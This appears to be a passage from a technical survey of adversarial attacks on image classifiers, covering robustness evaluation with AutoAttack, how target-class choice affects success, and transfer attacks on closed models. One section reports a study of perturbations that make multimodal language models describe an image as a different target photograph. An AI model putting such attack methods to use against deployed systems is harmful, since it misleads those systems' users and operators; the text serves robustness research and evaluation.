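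Several checks can reveal gradient masking without any knowledge of the defence. A one-step attack should not succeed more often than an attack with many steps, and an attack without access to the gradients should not succeed more often than one that has it. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses. The success rate should rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the whole image. If the results break any of these rules, the attack is at fault, and its failure is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

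The attacker's own loss can also mask gradients. Untargeted cross-entropy has the fading problem in reverse, because its gradient vanishes at the start of the attack, when the classifier is very confident in the correct label. Croce and Hein show this on a defended CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. Almost all the gradient entries were zero, and an untargeted cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 79.7%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions, made PGD far more effective. With the targeted DLR loss, accuracy fell to 41.2% at the same budget.

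### What Auto-PGD and AutoAttack automate

Croce and Hein responded with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that removes most of the choices an evaluator can get wrong. The user sets only the number of iterations. The attack starts with a large step of $2\varepsilon$ to explore the whole budget, and halves the step when progress slows. It also adds momentum.

Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step size at fixed checkpoints, which grow closer together towards the end. In a run of 100 iterations, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD treats the step as too large, and halves it, if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint improved the loss. It also halves the step if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far.

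Across 43 defended networks, average robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD, which sets the step size automatically. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%, so changing the loss reduced accuracy several times as much as automating the step size.

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD with two other methods and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails. With its standard settings it has four parts:

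| Part | Goal | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Untargeted | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with DLR loss | Nine target classes in turn | 100 iterations per target |
| FAB, a minimum-norm attack | Nine target classes in turn | 100 iterations per target |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | Untargeted | 5,000 queries |

Square Attack is included to detect gradient masking, because it does not use gradients and so is not stopped when they are zero. The targeted attacks are included because they find more errors. Outside MNIST, targeted Auto-PGD left a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks, by as much as 12 points. Part of the gain may come from additional runs, since the targeted version made nine per image and the untargeted version made five.

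Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks with deterministic defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, so a single attack with a single loss could have missed the failure.

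Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, count 9,727 forward and backward passes through the network per image for the full AutoAttack, more than half of them for Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, they matched all of AutoAttack's successes using only targeted Auto-PGD with a different choice of the nine targets, which took 1,900 passes. Their networks came from a benchmark of strong defences, so this does not show that the other attacks are unnecessary for testing a new defence that might mask its gradients.

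### What evaluators use in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it to keep masked gradients from inflating its results. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images at several L∞ budgets. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of defended classifiers. Researchers also still use plain PGD, as Durgule's study shows, especially when they want to follow an attack step by step.

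Comparisons of attacks support keeping Auto-PGD but running other attacks as well. *AttackBench* (2024) tested more than 100 implementations with the same limit on passes through the network and found that very few did clearly better than the rest. In their summary, Cinà and colleagues list Auto-PGD as one of four attacks that consistently did best, although one of the other three needs less computation on large images.

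Gradient masking still occurs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with its own testing software, describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". It cites work that found masked gradients under some settings even in TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training. It also cites work that found faulty gradients had exaggerated the strength of defences that clean the image with a diffusion model before classification. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) provides a checklist that many evaluators follow, but warns that an ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

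AutoAttack measures robust accuracy, which falls when any of its four attacks causes any misclassification. It does not measure how often an attack produces a label chosen in advance, even though two of the four aim at particular classes. Researchers who need the model to assign an image one specific wrong label have to run a separate targeted attack, and should report its loss function, step size, number of steps and stopping rule along with the perturbation budget.

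## How the choice of target class affects success

An attacker who wants an ImageNet classifier to mislabel a photograph can target any of 999 wrong labels, and some are much easier to reach than others. Two evaluators who run the same attack on the same network can therefore report very different success rates if they choose their targets differently.

### Best, average and worst case

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. In the best case, the attacker tries every wrong class and keeps the easiest one for that image. In the average case, the attacker picks one wrong class at random. In the worst case, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports the hardest. The best case amounts to an untargeted attack, because any wrong label will do. Success in the worst case means the attacker could have produced any wrong label.

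Suppose an attack on a ten-class network succeeds against each wrong class 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its average-case success rate is 80%. The best-case rate counts an image as a success if the attack works for any of the nine targets, so it is almost 100%. The worst-case rate counts an image only if the attack works for all nine, so it is $0.8^9$, or about 13%. Real targets are not independent, but the best-case rate is still never below the average, and the worst-case rate is never above it.

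The gap between best-case and worst-case success rates widens as the number of classes grows. With 999 wrong classes, an attack that succeeds against each of them 99.9% of the time has a worst-case rate of 37%. Attacking every class takes a lot of computation, so on ImageNet Carlini and Wagner drew 100 wrong classes at random and took the easiest and hardest. In the same example, sampling this way would give a worst-case rate of 90%. A random sample of 100 classes includes the hardest of the 999 only about one time in ten.

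A faster shortcut is to target the least likely class, which takes a single pass through the network to find. That class may not be the hardest to reach, though, because its score could rise quickly once the image starts to change.

Some test sets fix the targets in advance. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 attack competition, each supplied with its own target label. Fixed labels let different research groups attack the same pairs of image and target, but the success rate they measure is still close to the average case.

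### How far away the targets are

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the target label, and it succeeded on every image. The difference between the cases therefore shows up in the size of the perturbation, here with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Measure | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
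| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST | Pixels changed | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels changed | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet | Pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

For ImageNet, the paper labels the first and last columns "untargeted" and "least likely", but its text describes them as the easiest and hardest of 100 random classes. The last column may therefore understate the worst case.

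Images that the network already misclassifies lower the best-case average distance, because they need no change and count as zeros. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, so its best-case L2 distance of 0.17 would be about 0.21 without the zeros. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by using only images that the network classified correctly.

The choice of target matters least under the L∞ norm, where the hardest target is about twice as far away as the easiest. Under L2, the ratio rises from 1.9 on MNIST to 6.9 on ImageNet. When the attacker tries to change as few pixels as possible, reaching the least likely ImageNet class requires changing over 100 times as many pixels as reaching the easiest.

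One reason is that a few-pixel attack uses up the most influential pixels first. Suppose four pixels can raise the target's logit relative to the source's by 4, 3, 2 and 1. Closing a gap of 4 takes one pixel, but closing a gap of 10, which is only 2.5 times as large, takes all four. An L∞ attack changes every pixel from the start, so to close a larger gap it only has to change each pixel a little more.

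### When the choice hardly matters

The average worst-case L∞ distance is below the budget that evaluators normally use on all three datasets: 0.23 against 0.3 on MNIST, 4.8/255 against 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 2.6/255 against 4/255 on ImageNet. An attacker with white-box access to an undefended network can therefore reach almost any target on a typical image within these budgets, although some images may need a larger perturbation than the average. For example, PGD changed the classification of the previous section's dog photograph to "Persian cat", even though that class started near the bottom of the list.

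When the limit on pixel changes is tighter, the choice of target matters again, even on an undefended network. At a limit of 1/255, an attacker can typically cause some error on ImageNet, since the easiest target requires a maximum pixel change of 0.004 on average, or about 1/255. A random target requires about 1.5/255 on average, and the least likely class about 2.6/255. Carlini and Wagner write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255, is enough to produce any desired label. Their averages support this for the easiest targets but not for random or unlikely ones.

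A weak attack can also make the choice of target look more important than it is. Carlini and Wagner ran the one-step fast gradient sign method with every possible budget and counted it as failing only if no budget produced the target label. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99% of images in the best case, 51% in the average case and 1% in the worst case. On ImageNet, the rates were 100%, 2% and 0%. Stronger attacks reached the same targets with small budgets, so the low rates are mostly due to the one-step method rather than the network.

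Taking repeated small steps raised the ImageNet success rates to 100%, 99% and 98%. The perturbations were still larger than necessary, averaging 0.03 (7.7/255) for the least likely class, three times the distance Carlini and Wagner's own attack needed. At a budget of 4/255, an evaluator using the repeated-step attack would often conclude that the least likely class is out of reach, even though Carlini and Wagner's attack would usually reach it.

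A poor loss function also makes success depend more on the target class. On MNIST, the margin computed on probabilities succeeded 80% of the time in the best case, 44% with random targets and 18% in the worst case. The margin computed on logits succeeded every time in all three cases. An evaluator who finds large differences between targets on an undefended network should suspect the attack first.

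Defences can also push some targets beyond the usual perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the softened probabilities of a first. They still reached every target and concluded that the defence adds almost nothing. But on CIFAR-10 the average L∞ distance to a random target rose from 0.013 to 0.023, and the distance to the hardest target doubled to 0.038. The usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is therefore still enough to reach a random target on a typical image, but not the hardest one.

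### The distance to a target in a linear model

In a linear classifier, the attacker can calculate how far away each target is without running an attack. Let $G = S_s(x) - S_t(x)$ be the logit gap between the source class $s$ and the target class $t$, which is positive on a correctly classified image. Let $g = \nabla_x S_t - \nabla_x S_s$ be the difference between their gradients, which in a linear model is the same at every image. A perturbation $\delta$ narrows the gap by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, so the target overtakes the source when

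$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i > G$$

Under an L2 budget, the attacker gains most by pointing the whole perturbation in the direction of $g$. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ then narrows the gap by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction helps, which narrows the gap by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. This sum is the L1 norm of $g$. The smallest budgets that close the gap are therefore

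$$d_2 = \frac{G}{\|g\|_2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d_\infty = \frac{G}{\|g\|_1}$$

The four-pixel classifier from the previous section had a gap of 0.5 and gradient differences of 4, −2, 3 and −3. The L1 norm of these differences is 12, which gives the L∞ distance of 0.042 found there. Their L2 norm is 6.16, which gives an L2 distance of 0.081.

Melamed and colleagues prove the L2 formula and explain it as a distance divided by a speed. The logit gap is the distance that the target has to make up, and the norm of the gradient difference is the speed at which it does so. A class that is further behind can therefore get there first:

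| Target | Logit gap | Norm of gradient difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked class | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Lower-ranked class | 3 | 3 | 1 |

An attacker who goes by logits alone would choose the higher-ranked class and need twice the budget.

The choice of norm for the budget can also change which target is nearest. Suppose one target has a gap of 0.4 and a gradient difference of $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, and another has a gap of 0.5 and a gradient difference of $(2, 2, 2, 2)$. Both differences have an L2 norm of 4, so the first target is nearer under L2, at 0.1 against 0.125. Their L1 norms are 4 and 8, so the second target is nearer under L∞, at 0.0625 against 0.1. An L∞ budget therefore favours targets whose gradient difference is spread over many pixels.

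For an attacker who needs a particular label, the formula gives only a lower bound on the change required. It compares the target with the source class and ignores every other class, one of which may have a higher logit than both. Suppose that changing a single pixel by $u$ leaves the source's logit at 3, while the target's is $3u$ and a third class's is $2 + 2u$. At $u = 1$, the target's logit equals the source's, but the third class's is already 4, so the classifier doesn't output the target until $u$ passes 2. The formula is exact for the nearest class, because no other class's logit can exceed the source's before that point.

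### Choosing targets by distance

Evaluators who cannot afford to attack every class have to choose a few. The targeted parts of AutoAttack aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Melamed and colleagues choose the nine by estimated distance instead. Their method, MALT (short for "mesoscopic almost linearity targeting"), treats the network as if it were linear around the image and gives each candidate class the score

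$$\frac{S_s(x) - S_t(x)}{\|\nabla_x S_s(x) - \nabla_x S_t(x)\|}$$

The gap is positive here, so the class with the smallest score is the most promising target. The paper subtracts the logits in the opposite order, which makes every score negative. It also does not specify which norm the score uses, although its proof covers only L2 and its experiments use L∞ budgets.

MALT computes this score for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, which takes one backward pass per class. It then runs Auto-PGD with the DLR loss on the nine classes with the smallest scores and stops as soon as one attack succeeds. Two earlier attacks, DeepFool and FAB, also pick targets by treating the network as linear, but they repeat the choice at every step, whereas MALT makes it only once, at the original image.

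The order in which an attack tries target classes can affect whether it succeeds. On two ImageNet photographs, both the targeted and untargeted parts of AutoAttack failed, but MALT succeeded by attacking the class with the 18th-highest logit on one and the 52nd-highest on the other. Neither class was among the nine that AutoAttack targeted.

Such images are very rare. Melamed and colleagues tested nine networks from RobustBench, with budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. On Swin-L, an ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 59.84% under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack, a difference of three images in the 5,000-image test set. The largest gain across the nine networks was 0.07 points, or seven of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images. They claim a gain on every network, but on one CIFAR-100 network robust accuracy was 39.18% under both attacks.

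MALT's larger benefit is speed. It ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about three and a half times as fast on CIFAR-100. The speedup is smaller on CIFAR-100 because AutoAttack's first attacks succeed on more images there, so fewer images go through its slow attacks.

MALT is faster than AutoAttack because it drops all of AutoAttack's attacks except targeted Auto-PGD. The other three found no additional adversarial examples on these networks. The new ordering of target classes doesn't save time by itself, since nine runs of targeted Auto-PGD take the same time whichever classes they target, and computing the scores adds slightly more.

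To check whether 100 candidate classes were enough, Melamed and colleagues scored all 1,000 on Swin-L, and robust accuracy stayed at 59.84%. A larger share of successful attacks hit the first-ranked target when MALT ranked the targets than when logits did, so MALT's score does predict which targets will succeed.

The choice of attack mattered more than the order of the targets. When Melamed and colleagues kept MALT's targets on Swin-L but replaced Auto-PGD with FAB, robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points to 60.64%, meaning the attack succeeded less often. That difference is over ten times MALT's full improvement over AutoAttack.

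The choice of target matters on these networks because most attacks on them fail. Swin-L classifies 79.18% of clean images correctly and 59.84% under MALT. Only about a quarter of the correctly classified images change label, and the rest keep their label under all nine targets. An evaluator who tries only one target per image can easily miss the one that works.

### How nearly linear the networks are

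The distance formula relies on the gradient staying roughly the same between the original image and the adversarial one. Melamed and colleagues measured how much it changes. They took a step $v$ away from each test image, divided it into 100 equal parts and computed

$$\alpha = \frac{\|\nabla N(x) - \nabla N(x+v)\|}{\|\nabla N(x)\|}$$

after each part, where $N$ is the network's output. A value of 0 means that the gradient has not changed at all, as in a linear model.

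The gradient barely changed in random directions on either an ImageNet or a CIFAR-100 network. In the direction of the gradient, which an attacker follows, each small part of the step also changed it very little, but these changes added up. By the end of the step, the total change was clearly larger and varied more between images. When Melamed and colleagues plotted the logits along attack paths, the curves stayed close to the straight lines predicted from the gradient at the original image.

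According to Melamed and colleagues' theory, the relative change should shrink, or at least not grow, as images get larger. An ImageNet photograph has almost 50 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-100 image, and the average change was about the same on both, which they count in favour of the theory. But the two networks also differed in architecture, training data and budget, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of image size alone.

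They also prove a version of the claim for a much simpler network with two layers and a single output, whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace of all possible images. For perturbations at right angles to that subspace, the gradient changes little compared with its own size. According to earlier work that the paper builds on, adversarial perturbations exist in those directions. The theorem does not extend to deep networks with a thousand classes.

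Carlini and Wagner found something similar on undefended networks. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they drew a straight line from each original image to its adversarial example. The target class's logit rose almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9.

The failures of the fast gradient sign method seem to contradict this. If an undefended ImageNet network were close to linear, one step along the gradient should reach far more than 2% of random targets. Both results can hold, because the logit may rise steadily along a path that can't be found from the gradient at the starting point. Melamed and colleagues accept that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at these distances, and they tested MALT only on networks built to resist attacks. It is less certain how well its ranking works on undefended networks, but an attacker with white-box access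 to such a network seldom needs to choose targets carefully.

The distance estimate is probably also least accurate for hard images, where it would be most useful. The logits curved more for the photograph that needed the 52nd-ranked class than in the other examples. Melamed and colleagues suspect that hard images are hard partly because the network is less linear around them.

### Target rank in transfer attacks

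When an attack has to transfer to a second network, the choice of target matters much more. Zhao and colleagues measured this by ranking all 1,000 ImageNet classes by the network's prediction for each original image and then aiming at classes further and further down the list. The budget was 16/255, and the attacks ran for 300 steps. The figures are the percentages of images that the second network gave the target label:

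| Rank of the target | Target logit | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 83.8 | 89.9 | 82.6 |
| 10th | 81.3 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| 200th | 75.0 | 49.7 | 58.4 |
| 500th | 71.0 | 43.1 | 53.6 |
| 800th | 65.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| 1,000th | 52.8 | 25.1 | 38.2 |

The second-ranked class is the most likely wrong class, and the 1,000th-ranked class is the least likely. Po+Trip, an earlier loss, strengthens the gradient as the attack proceeds and pushes the image away from its source class.

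With the target-logit loss, success falls from 83.8% for the highest-ranked target to 52.8% for the lowest. With cross-entropy, it falls from 89.9% to 25.1%, more than twice as many percentage points. Randomly drawn targets have an average rank of about 500, so an evaluator who uses them would report roughly 71% success with the target-logit loss and 43% with cross-entropy.

The target's rank also changes which loss works best. Cross-entropy is the best of the three against the second-ranked class and the worst against every other rank in the table. Zhao and colleagues point out that a study that tested only the easiest target would recommend the wrong loss. The fading gradient probably explains part of the reversal. Cross-entropy stops widening the target's lead once the first network is confident, and a narrow lead may be enough for the attack to transfer when the second network already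 ranks the target highly.

Success also declines unevenly. With the target-logit loss, it drops by 13 points between the second-ranked class and the 500th, and by 18 points between the 500th and the last. With cross-entropy, it drops by 47 and 18 points over the same ranges. Attacks using the target-logit loss therefore keep most of their success on ordinary targets, and their larger drop comes on the least likely ones.

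### The source image and the source class

The source image affects every target through the source class's logit. If the classifier is very confident in the correct label, the gap to every other class is large. Because the distance to a target is its gap divided by its gradient norm, a higher source logit can also change which target is nearest. Suppose one target has a gap of 1 and a gradient norm of 1, and another has a gap of 3 and a gradient norm of 2. Their distances are 1 and 1.5, so the first is nearer. If the source's logit is 2 higher on another image and everything else is the same, the gaps are 3 and 5 and the distances are 3 and 2.5. The second target is now nearer because the same increase in gap adds less distance when the gradient norm is larger.

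Carlini and Wagner attacked one image of each MNIST digit with each of the nine wrong digits as the target. Under L2, they could hardly tell most of the altered images from the originals. Turning a 7 into a 6 was the hardest case under L∞, and probably also when they minimised the number of changed pixels. It was also one of the few L2 attacks with a visible perturbation. Because they used only one image per digit, the difficulty may be due as much to that particular 7 as to sevens in general.

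In the same test on CIFAR-10, nobody could see the perturbation for any pair of classes under L2 or L∞, so looking at the images doesn't show which pairs are hard. Finding that out would take a table of the distances for each pair, averaged over many images.

A targeted attack can also start from a blank image. Carlini and Wagner attacked an entirely black image and an entirely white one, with each of the ten digits as the target. The network already classified the black image as a 1 and the white one as an 8, so those two cases needed no change. An earlier attack that changed only a few pixels of a blank image had produced recognisable drawings of 0, 2, 3 and 5. With Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, none of the ten digits was recognisable, so an attacker can reach a target class from a blank image without making the image look like that class.

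Zhao and colleagues tested targeted perturbations that do not depend on the source image. Starting from a plain grey image, they computed one perturbation for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 16/255, and added each one to all 1,000 of their photographs. With the target-logit loss, the perturbed photographs received the target label 65.9% of the time on VGG-16, 22.8% on ResNet-50, 21.8% on DenseNet-121 and 4.7% on Inception-v3.

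How much the source image matters depends on the network and the attack. On VGG-16, the same perturbation works on about two thirds of photographs, whatever they show, while on Inception-v3 the attacker nearly always has to fit the perturbation to the photograph. With cross-entropy as the loss instead, the success rates were only 20.1% on VGG-16 and 2.6% on Inception-v3.

### Are similar classes easier targets?

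Similarity between the original and target classes has two opposing effects on a targeted attack. Similar classes tend to have smaller logit gaps, which should make a photograph of one dog breed easier to turn into another breed than into an airplane. But their gradients also tend to be similar, so the difference between the gradients is small and a perturbation of a given size closes less of the gap. The distance formula shows which effect is stronger.

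Take a linear classifier in which every class's weights have length 1, and an image of length 10 that points exactly in the direction of the source class's weights. If the angle between the source's and the target's weights is $\theta$, then

$$G = 10(1-\cos\theta), \qquad \|g\|_2 = \sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}, \qquad d_2 = 10\sin(\theta/2)$$

A similar class at 30 degrees has a gap of 1.34 and a distance of 2.59. An unrelated class at 90 degrees has a gap of 10 and a distance of 7.07. The similar class's gap is 7.5 times smaller, but its distance is only 2.7 times smaller.

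For a less typical image, the order can reverse. Suppose the gap is 1 to the similar class and 2 to the unrelated one. The norms of the gradient differences depend only on the classes, so they are still 0.52 and 1.41. The distances are now 1.93 and 1.41, so the unrelated class is nearer. In this model, similar classes are easier targets for images that are typical of their class, but not necessarily for others.

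In a real network, the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the final features, so the formula holds exactly for changes to those features but not for changes to pixels. Weng and colleagues point out that the weight vectors of different classes usually differ in length. A class with a longer weight vector gains more from the same change in features, so it can be an easy target even if it doesn't resemble the source.

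The transfer results by rank indirectly support the intuition that classes similar to the correct one are easier targets. Highly ranked wrong classes are often similar to the correct one, and they were the easiest targets for all three losses. But rank also depends on the particular photograph, including anything in the background. Zhao and colleagues did not measure similarity separately, so their results cannot show whether it matters once rank is accounted for.

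The most direct measurement comes from multimodal language models, which take an image and answer in text, rather than from classifiers. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attacks these models. They have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker picks a second photograph as the target and tries to make the model describe the altered image as if it showed what the target shows. The attacker computes the alteration on freely available image networks, with a budget of 16/255, and relies on it transferring to the attacked model. The attack counts as a success if GPT-4o rates the similarity between the model's descriptions of the adversarial image and the target photograph as at least 0.5 out of 1.

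Jia and colleagues paired 1,000 source photographs with randomly chosen targets and tested the resulting attacks on 12 models. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to measure how similar the two clean photographs in each pair were. On all 12 models, average similarity was higher for successful attacks than for failed ones. The averages were 0.474 and 0.466 on the six open models, and 0.475 and 0.466 on the six closed models. The difference was largest on GPT-5.5 (0.478 against 0.463) and smallest on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.474 against 0.470).

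Jia and colleagues call these differences small. They claim only an association, not a cause, because they sorted the pairs by outcome after the attacks. They report only averages, so it is unclear how the differences compare with the ordinary variation between pairs. The agreement across models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they tested all 12 on the same 1,000 pairs.

The scoring method could produce the same pattern by itself. If the source photograph already resembles the target, the model's description of it is already closer to the target's, and a weaker attack can push the rating past 0.5. Similarity gives no such advantage when scoring an ordinary classifier, because it either outputs the target label or does not. A proper test would choose similar and dissimilar targets in advance for the same source images, match them by logit gap, and compare how often the attack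 succeeds.

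## Targeted attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker who has a network's weights can usually make it output any label. Many companies keep their models' weights private, so the attacker must either send images to the model and learn from its outputs, or build the adversarial example on a different network and hope that it transfers to the target model.

The first option is a query-based attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, distinguish score-based attacks, which use the model's output scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only its predicted label. A score-based attacker can try a small change to the image and keep it if the target class's score rises. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, uses scores in a similar way. A small change usually leaves the label the same, so a decision-based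 attacker often starts from a photograph of the target class and moves it towards the original image while the model still outputs the target label. Query-based attacks can take thousands of queries per image, whereas a transfer attack needs none.

### Why the target label gets lost

Suppose a perturbation built on one network changes that network's prediction from "dog" to "ostrich". On a second network, it lowers the logit for "dog" from 10 to 6 and raises "ostrich" from 2 to 7, but it also raises "fox" from 6 to 8, so the network predicts "fox". The perturbation succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one, even though it moved the "dog" and "ostrich" logits in the intended directions.

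Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, argue that targeted attacks transfer poorly because the boundaries between classes differ from one network to the next. They ran targeted PGD on VGG-19 and tested the perturbed images on four other ImageNet networks. The attack produced the target label on 95.67% of images on VGG-19 and on 0.20% to 0.31% on the other networks, close to the 0.1% expected from picking one of the 1,000 labels at random.

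Zhao and colleagues measured the same gap on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, using 100 images made using four public networks. Their best attack produced the target label on 18% of images and removed the correct label on 51%. The real gap is probably larger, because the service returns up to ten labels, and a targeted attack succeeded if the target appeared anywhere among them, while an untargeted attack succeeded only if the correct label disappeared from the whole list.

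Zhao and colleagues also removed the limit on perturbation size, and the perturbations began to resemble objects of the target class. They infer that targeted transfer depends on features that many networks learn and people can recognise, whereas untargeted transfer can exploit patterns that mean nothing to people. Even without the limit, attacks built on ResNet-50 with the target-logit loss made DenseNet-121 predict the target class for only 84.1% of images, and VGG-16 for 74.2%.

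### More steps and a different loss

Earlier researchers had usually stopped targeted transfer attacks after 20 steps or fewer, as they did with untargeted ones. Zhao and colleagues showed that untargeted attacks reach their best transfer rate quickly, but targeted attacks keep improving for much longer. They built attacks on ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested them on DenseNet-121. After 20 steps, 26.9% of attacks using cross-entropy loss succeeded, compared with 29.3% of those using the target-logit loss. After 300 steps, the rates were 42.6% and 72.5%.

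Both changes were necessary for the full gain. Attacks using cross-entropy improved little after the first 100 steps because its gradient faded, while attacks using the target-logit loss kept improving. Running 300 steps took about three seconds per image.

Stopping early can also rank attacks in the wrong order. In a test with several source networks, the Po+Trip loss beat cross-entropy 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but lost 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

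The choice of networks affects the success rate as much as the choice of loss. After 300 steps with the target-logit loss, attacks built on DenseNet-121 made ResNet-50 predict the target class 43.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% for attacks built on VGG-16 and 2.9% for those built on Inception-v3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are better source networks because of their skip connections, which carry features past some of the layers. Inception-v3 was also the hardest network to attack, with a success rate of at most 9.4%.

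### Calibrating the logits

The other remedy for the fading gradient, dividing the logits by a constant $T$, is closely related to the target-logit loss, as Weng and colleagues show. The cross-entropy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i \ne t} P_i\,\big(\nabla_x S_i - \nabla_x S_t\big)$$

where the probabilities $P_i$ come from the divided logits. When $T$ is very large, all $N$ classes have nearly the same probability, $1/N$. The sum is then close to the average gradient of all the classes minus the target's gradient. Weng and colleagues argue that the class weights in the last layer nearly cancel out when added up, so only $-\nabla_x S_t / T$ remains. PGD uses only the sign, so each step is nearly the same as with the target-logit loss.

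The constant therefore lets the attacker choose a loss between ordinary cross-entropy, at $T = 1$, and the target-logit loss. For attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, Weng and colleagues measured success rates of 42.7% at $T = 1$, 77.8% at $T = 5$, 72.3% at $T = 100$ and 71.8% with the target-logit loss. The best constant depends on the source network. For attacks from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, the success rate was only 7.8% at $T = 5$, compared with 13.9% with the target-logit loss.

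To avoid this choice, they also tried dividing the logits at each step by the gap between the two highest. This gave success rates of 76.5% from ResNet-50 and 14.5% from VGG-16. None of these changes helped against Google Cloud Vision, where the target-logit loss succeeded on 16 of 100 images, $T = 5$ on 15 and the gap method on 12.

### Momentum and altered copies of the image

The remaining methods try to stop the perturbation from fitting the source network too closely. Momentum keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients and steps according to its sign:

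$$m \leftarrow \mu\, m + \frac{g}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m)$$

Here $g$ is the current gradient and $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep. A direction that helps at only one step has less influence on the total than one that helps repeatedly.

Input transformations change the image before it is passed to the source network. The diverse-inputs method randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, so the perturbation has to work at many sizes and positions. The translation-invariant method approximates the average gradient over shifted copies of the image by blurring a single gradient, which takes less computation than calculating a gradient for each copy.

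When Zhao and colleagues tested the three methods separately, only diverse inputs produced substantial targeted transfer, but combining all three worked best. They suggest that diverse inputs do better than the translation method because the transformation changes at every step. Momentum steadies the search but doesn't give the attacker better information about the target class. The attacks behind the success rates above for the target-logit loss and logit calibration used all three methods, except in the test without a budget, where they left out momentum because it made the attacks worse.

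Later transformations are more elaborate. Object-based diverse inputs, for example, pastes the adversarial image onto a randomly chosen 3D object and renders it under random lighting from a random angle. The resulting attacks transfer better than those using random resizing and padding, but take about three times as long per image.

### Mixing in features from other images

An attacker can also disturb the source network's internal features. Clean feature mixup first stores the features of ordinary photographs. During the attack, it picks some of the network's layers at random and mixes the stored features into those of the adversarial image:

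$$z' = (1-a)\,z + a\,z^{\text{clean}}$$

where $z$ is the adversarial image's features at one layer, $z^{\text{clean}}$ the features of another photograph, and $a$ a random mixing ratio for each channel. The perturbation must still produce the target label with these other features in the way.

Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, point out that random photographs are not the most disruptive features possible. Their method adds a second disturbance, $\Delta z$, which it adjusts to make the attack fail:

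$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\Delta z}\ L(x+\delta,\,t;\ \Delta z)$$

The attack carries $\Delta z$ over from the previous step and updates it in a few random layers, using the same backward pass that updates the image. Solving the inner problem properly at every step would be slow.

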